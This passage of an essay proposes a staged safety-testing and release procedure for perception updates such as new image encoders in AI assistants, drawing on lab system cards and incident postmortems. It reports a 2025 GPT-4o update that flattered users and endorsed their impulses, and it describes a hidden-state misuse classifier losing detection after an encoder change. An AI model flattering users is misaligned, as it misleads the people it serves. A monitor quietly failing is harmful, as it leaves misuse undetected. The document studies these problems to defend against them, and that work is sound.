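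If the encoder passes text to the language component, all four combinations of old and new encoder and language component will normally run. If it passes vectors, the old language component may not accept the new encoder's output, or may accept it but be unable to interpret it. The laboratory should first ask the system a few simple questions about the images, because a refusal from a system that cannot make out the picture is weak evidence about its safety training.

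To run a missing combination of encoder and language component, a laboratory usually trains a projector for it, but this introduces a third change. To measure the effect of that change, the laboratory can also train a new projector for the old encoder and old language component, using the same data and method, and compare the result with the original system. If retraining the projector alone changes the refusal rate by 2 percentage points, a 3-point difference in the new combination is weak evidence that the new encoder is responsible.

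If training a projector is too expensive, the laboratory can still compare the old and new language components on requests without images and on written descriptions of the images. This shows how the language component's behaviour on text has changed. It doesn't show how much of the remaining difference comes from the new encoder and how much from the encoder's interaction with the new language component, so the laboratory should report that difference as a joint effect.

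## A release procedure for perception updates

Before releasing a named model, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compare its safety with that of an earlier model and publish some of the results. None of the three appears to have published a rule for when a new encoder, image size limit or speech recogniser requires fresh safety tests, though they may do more internally.

### What laboratories report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most direct test of images. OpenAI sent GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, disallowed requests that combined text and pictures, then measured the share of safe replies. Astra generally did better. It scored lower on hateful content, a difference OpenAI calls "not statistically significant", though the decline could still be real. The test also contains only disallowed requests, so it can't show whether pictures make the model refuse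 harmless ones.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) includes a table comparing the model with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Image safety changed by 0.0 percentage points, safety in several languages worsened by 5.4 points, and unjustified refusals worsened by 1.1 points. The table omits counts of flips, test sizes and uncertainty ranges, and it has no rows for audio or video, though the model accepts both. Google's staff read the flagged replies and judged that nearly all the losses were false alarms or not "egregious". Reading only the losses would bias the comparison towards the new version. For child safety, the model also had to meet launch thresholds set by expert teams.

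Less has been published on audio tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) covers speech recognisers that developers can put in front of a language model. It lists the kinds of safety evaluation Google carried out but gives no results and no comparison with an earlier recogniser. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), about a voice model, compares versions on capability but gives no safety scores. On a test of spoken conversation, the new model scored 36.1% and its predecessor 21.5%.

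Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes mixed results compared with the earlier Mythos 5. The new model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The card's headings place multimodal tests only under capabilities, although the harmful-request tests may include images. Better vision also tends to arrive with other changes, so comparing two whole models can't show which differences came from perception. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, lists better vision alongside coding and reasoning.

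New tests for the most serious risks are usually triggered by added capability. Google did not repeat its full frontier-safety evaluation for Gemini 3.8 Flash because it found no "meaningful new capabilities" compared with 3.7 Flash, and it used similar reasoning for the speech recognisers. According to Fortune (2025), a pledge that AI companies made at the White House in 2023 similarly called for safety reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. Neither trigger would apply to a cheaper encoder that makes an assistant overlook warning labels, because it adds no capability.

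### Two faults that passed testing

Neither of the best-documented recent failures began with a perception update, but both show how a faulty release can pass ordinary tests.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. The updated model did well in offline tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. On 28 April it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

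Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in how the company served its models. One fault, beginning on 5 August 2025, sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine load-balancing change. Anthropic released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Evaluations could similarly miss an image-resizing fault on some servers, since the model would still write fluently about a blurred photograph.

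### What the law covers

Anthropic says its compliance framework addresses rules including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Neither of these two singles out perception components.

The Californian law requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Each developer explains in its safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The report covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. An assistant that misread medicine labels for thousands of people, one at a time, would not meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows the Californian law.

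Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU code agree to update their risk report if they have reason to think their case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for example after a material change in capability or use. An encoder upgrade could qualify if it let a model guide somebody through weapons work from photographs, but not if it only increased needless refusals. Other law, such as product liability, may apply once someone has been hurt, but it doesn't specify which tests to run before a release.

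### A proposed procedure

The nine steps below are a proposal. They combine practices from software, driving and AI laboratories, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

This section uses an invented example. A laboratory sells an assistant that answers questions about photographs, and its perception team wants to install an image encoder that reads small print better. The team has trained a new projector without changing the language component. Four people make most of the decisions: the perception lead, who proposes the update; a safety lead, who does not report to the perception lead; a release manager; and the engineer on call.

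#### 1. Register the consumers

The perception lead lists every system that depends on the encoder, and the release manager checks the list against access logs, because an unlisted system won't be tested. Testing can't start until each system has a named owner.

The list contains the assistant, a harmful-image filter, an automatic grader and a photo search index. No other systems appear in the logs, but the safety lead adds a fifth, a classifier that reads the language model's hidden states to detect misuse. OpenAI added classifiers of this kind to its safeguards for GPT-5.6. They are easy to overlook because they never read the encoder's output directly. But new visual tokens change the hidden states, so such a classifier can start to fail to detect misuse even though neither it nor the language model has changed.

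#### 2. Class the change by how far it can spread

| Change | Example | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays identical on stored inputs | Faster code for the same encoder | Check that outputs match on every type of server, then release in stages |
| Output changes, the other components stay | Lower resolution, token pruning, a new speech recogniser | All the steps below |
| New vectors and a new projector | A new encoder | All the steps below, plus a retrained projector for the old encoder as a control |
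| The language component changes too | Further training to suit a new encoder | All the steps below, all four combinations of old and new components, and the usual tests for a new model |

The size of a change is a poor guide to its class. Changing one word in a resolution setting can remove more detail from a warning label than replacing the network does. The safety lead chooses the class, because the team that built the update has a reason to prefer the lightest tests. The new encoder belongs in the third row.

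#### 3. Fix the margins before testing

The safety lead writes down the largest acceptable worsening on each measure before anyone has results, because a team that chose the limits afterwards could choose ones that let the update through. For this update, the limits are 1 percentage point more harmful requests answered, 2 points more harmless requests refused, and 1 point more hazards missed. The first limit allows up to one extra harmful answer per 100 harmful requests, and every release rule allows some risk of this kind.

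The plan also limits the total loss relative to a fixed older version, because small losses add up quickly when releases are frequent. The index in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for three successive Flash models, dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, a span of 43 days.

#### 4. Run paired tests at three levels

The laboratory keeps an exact copy of the old version and reruns it on the same requests as the new one, rather than relying on published scores. OpenAI warns that results from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and data change, and that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

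First, the testers check the test. They run the old version against itself to measure noise, then against a copy that receives deliberately blurred pictures. If the test doesn't flag the blurred copy, the test is faulty. Testing mistakes do happen. For example, OpenAI published Astra's results on a set of health questions on 3 September, then corrected them on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

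At the component level, testers measure whether the encoder can read warnings at different sizes and angles and recognise common hazard symbols. At the interface level, they have both versions describe the same pictures and answer the same requests with a blank image attached. With a text interface, they would also compare transcripts for lost negations and changed numbers. At the system level, they measure refusals and hazard reports with and without the product's own instructions. They do both because Anthropic found that safety instructions in its app's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, and outside developers may not use those instructions.

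The plan allows two candidates, each tested on fresh requests. To keep the overall error rate at 5%, the upper bounds use a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 1.645. Each cell below gives the observed worsening in percentage points, then the upper bound, which is the largest worsening consistent with the data. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Measure | Requests | Margin | First candidate | Second candidate |
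|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 6,000 | 1.0 | −1.2, at most −0.7 | 0.2, at most 0.8 |
| Harmless requests refused | 4,000 | 2.0 | 3.0, at most 3.8 | 0.4, at most 1.0 |
| Hazards missed | 3,000 | 1.0 | −4.4, at most −3.3 | −5.0, at most −3.9 |

The first candidate fails. It refuses more requests of every kind, and the testers find that needless refusals rise by almost the same amount with a blank image. The old and new versions give similar descriptions of ordinary photographs. These results suggest that the form of the vectors has shifted the refusal threshold, so the perception team retrains the projector on more varied data. The second candidate passes on all three measures. The safety lead confirms that the testers followed the plan but can't relax a margin at this point.

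#### 5. Rerun the filters and graders

Laboratories run separate safety models alongside the main one. OpenAI, for example, uses a multimodal model to check the images going into and out of its ChatGPT Images 2.5 generator. These safeguards also change between model releases. OpenAI says it continuously improves its image-safety classifiers. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic noted that an earlier text had described only the initial version of one safeguard. A laboratory therefore has to test a new encoder with the filters that will run beside it on release day.

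In the example, the classifier that reads hidden states caught 92% of labelled misuse involving images with the old encoder. With the new encoder, it catches 84% at the same cut-off and false-alarm rate. Its owner refuses to approve the release until she has retrained it and it catches 92% again. The harmful-image filter and the search index stay on the old encoder for now, and moving each of them will be a separate change with its own tests. The grader also stays on the old encoder, so that the same grader scores both versions.

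#### 6. Have people review every severe negative flip

The second candidate answered 150 harmful requests that the old version had refused and missed 60 hazards that the old version had reported. Of these 210 negative flips, 41 fell into categories the safety lead had marked in advance as severe, such as poisoning and child safety. The testers ran each of these 41 cases ten more times on both versions. In 29 of them the two versions behaved alike, so the flip was noise.

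Three reviewers read the other 12, mixed with positive flips from the same categories, without knowing which version wrote which reply. They judge nine of the new answers too vague to help anyone cause harm. In the remaining three, the new version missed the symbol for compressed gas. Three failures could be due to chance or a real weakness, so the testers photograph 200 more cylinders. The old version reports the symbol in 181 of the pictures and the new one in 188. The safety lead accepts the update and records the reason. She would have blocked it if the new version had done clearly worse, even though it had passed the checks on average scores.

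#### 7. Run the new version in parallel

For a week, the laboratory sends a sample of live requests to both versions and shows users only the old version's answers. This reveals pictures and questions that nobody thought to include in the tests. The new version must not carry out actions, because with access to tools it might send a second copy of an email or place a duplicate order.

Users' photographs are private, so the release manager samples only customers who have agreed to it and has the system store verdicts and token counts instead of pictures. This makes unusual cases harder to investigate, as Anthropic found in 2025. During the week, 9% of the images people send are tall screenshots, but the test set has none. The testers write 500 requests with their own screenshots, find no loss beyond the margins, and keep the requests for later releases.

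Like replay, parallel running can't show what happens after the first reply.

#### 8. Release in stages with a tested rollback

The new encoder goes to employees first, then to 1%, 10%, 50% and finally all users. Each conversation stays on one version. The release manager approves each stage. The engineer on call can restore the old version at any time without asking, because waiting for permission would prolong any harm.

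A rollback has to restore the encoder, projector, resizing rules and classifier cut-offs together, since a partial rollback would create a combination that nobody has tested. The team practises the full rollback before the first stage of the release.

A lack of user complaints is weak evidence that a release is safe, so the laboratory has reviewers read a random sample of replies. It also sends a photograph of small print to each group of servers every hour.

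At the 10% stage, that photograph comes back unreadable from one group in twelve because an old image library there shrinks pictures before the new code shrinks them again. The engineer on call restores the old version within 20 minutes. The release manager restarts the stage two days later, after the library has been replaced.

#### 9. Add each incident to the suite

Within a week, the safety lead makes sure that there is a permanent test for the fault, in this case a check for double resizing on every server group. OpenAI similarly tests new models against jailbreaks found earlier.

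Old failures belong on a separate list, outside the margin calculation, because they make the next version look better. In OpenAI's card, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI expected this, partly because attackers had designed those prompts to defeat earlier models.

### Objections

Cost is a fair objection, and most of the cost is in writing the requests. If the testers send the harmful and harmless requests in all four arms described earlier, two candidates need about 172,000 replies. With 2,000 tokens in and 500 out for each, that would cost roughly $6,200 at Fable 5.2's list prices. Writing two fresh sets of 13,000 requests would cost far more, because at five minutes a request it would take one person more than a year. A laboratory can spread this work over many releases by reusing most requests and replacing some each time, but the first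 release under the procedure will be slow.

Strict margins also block some good updates. If the second candidate were exactly as likely as the old version to answer harmful requests, it would still fail that test about 6% of the time. Setting margins for twenty categories would raise that failure rate sharply, so the procedure uses three fixed overall margins and leaves smaller categories to the human review. As a result, moderate harm in one small category is more likely to go undetected. A laboratory that can't accept that risk in a category such as child safety would need to collect enough requests to give the category its own margin.

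False alarms that delay a release also make users less safe. The new encoder detects 5 more hazards in every 100 than the old one. If 1,000 users a day photograph something dangerous, each week of delay leaves about 350 more hazards unreported. A laboratory should consider these missed hazards when it decides how long each stage lasts.

A fixed suite loses value as developers learn to pass it, even if nobody cheats. OpenAI has retired two of its prompt-injection tests because recent models score too well on them. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes models that did well on standard benchmarks but much worse under adversarial tests, with both images and text. Half of the fixed jailbreak prompts in OpenAI's card came from an attacking model that had not supplied training data, which is a partial remedy. The safety lead could similarly hide part of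 the suite from the perception team and replace perhaps a third of the open part with each release. The old version then has to answer the new requests too, which is another reason to keep it.

Some security fixes can't wait for the full procedure. If attackers are using a flaw in the program that opens image files to take over servers, the security lead and the safety lead can agree to install the fix everywhere after a few hours of testing with the small-print photographs and a few hundred requests, and finish the remaining steps within a week. The exception covers only the fix, because a new encoder shipped in the same package would otherwise go out without full testing. An encoder trained to resist adversarial images also needs paired tests, however urgent it seems, because it changes the vectors for every picture.

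### A reduced version for small teams

A team of three that rents a model, or downloads an open one, can do most of this in a day or two. They need a list of what uses the perception output, a pinned version of the model, and 300 requests with images: 100 harmful, 100 harmless but risky-sounding, and 100 showing hazards. Running the requests on both versions would cost about $22 at the prices above. The set is small enough for someone to read every reply that changed.

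This catches only large shifts. If 15 of the 100 harmful requests went from refusal to answer and 3 went the other way, that imbalance would be unlikely to arise by chance (p is about 0.008), but a 2-point drop in the refusal rate would go unnoticed. The blank-image study showed that large shifts do occur.

The team should use the new version itself for a few days and keep the old one available for a month, or until the provider retires it. If the team has few users, it can skip the parallel run. One person may have to fill several of the roles, but whoever built the update should not approve it.
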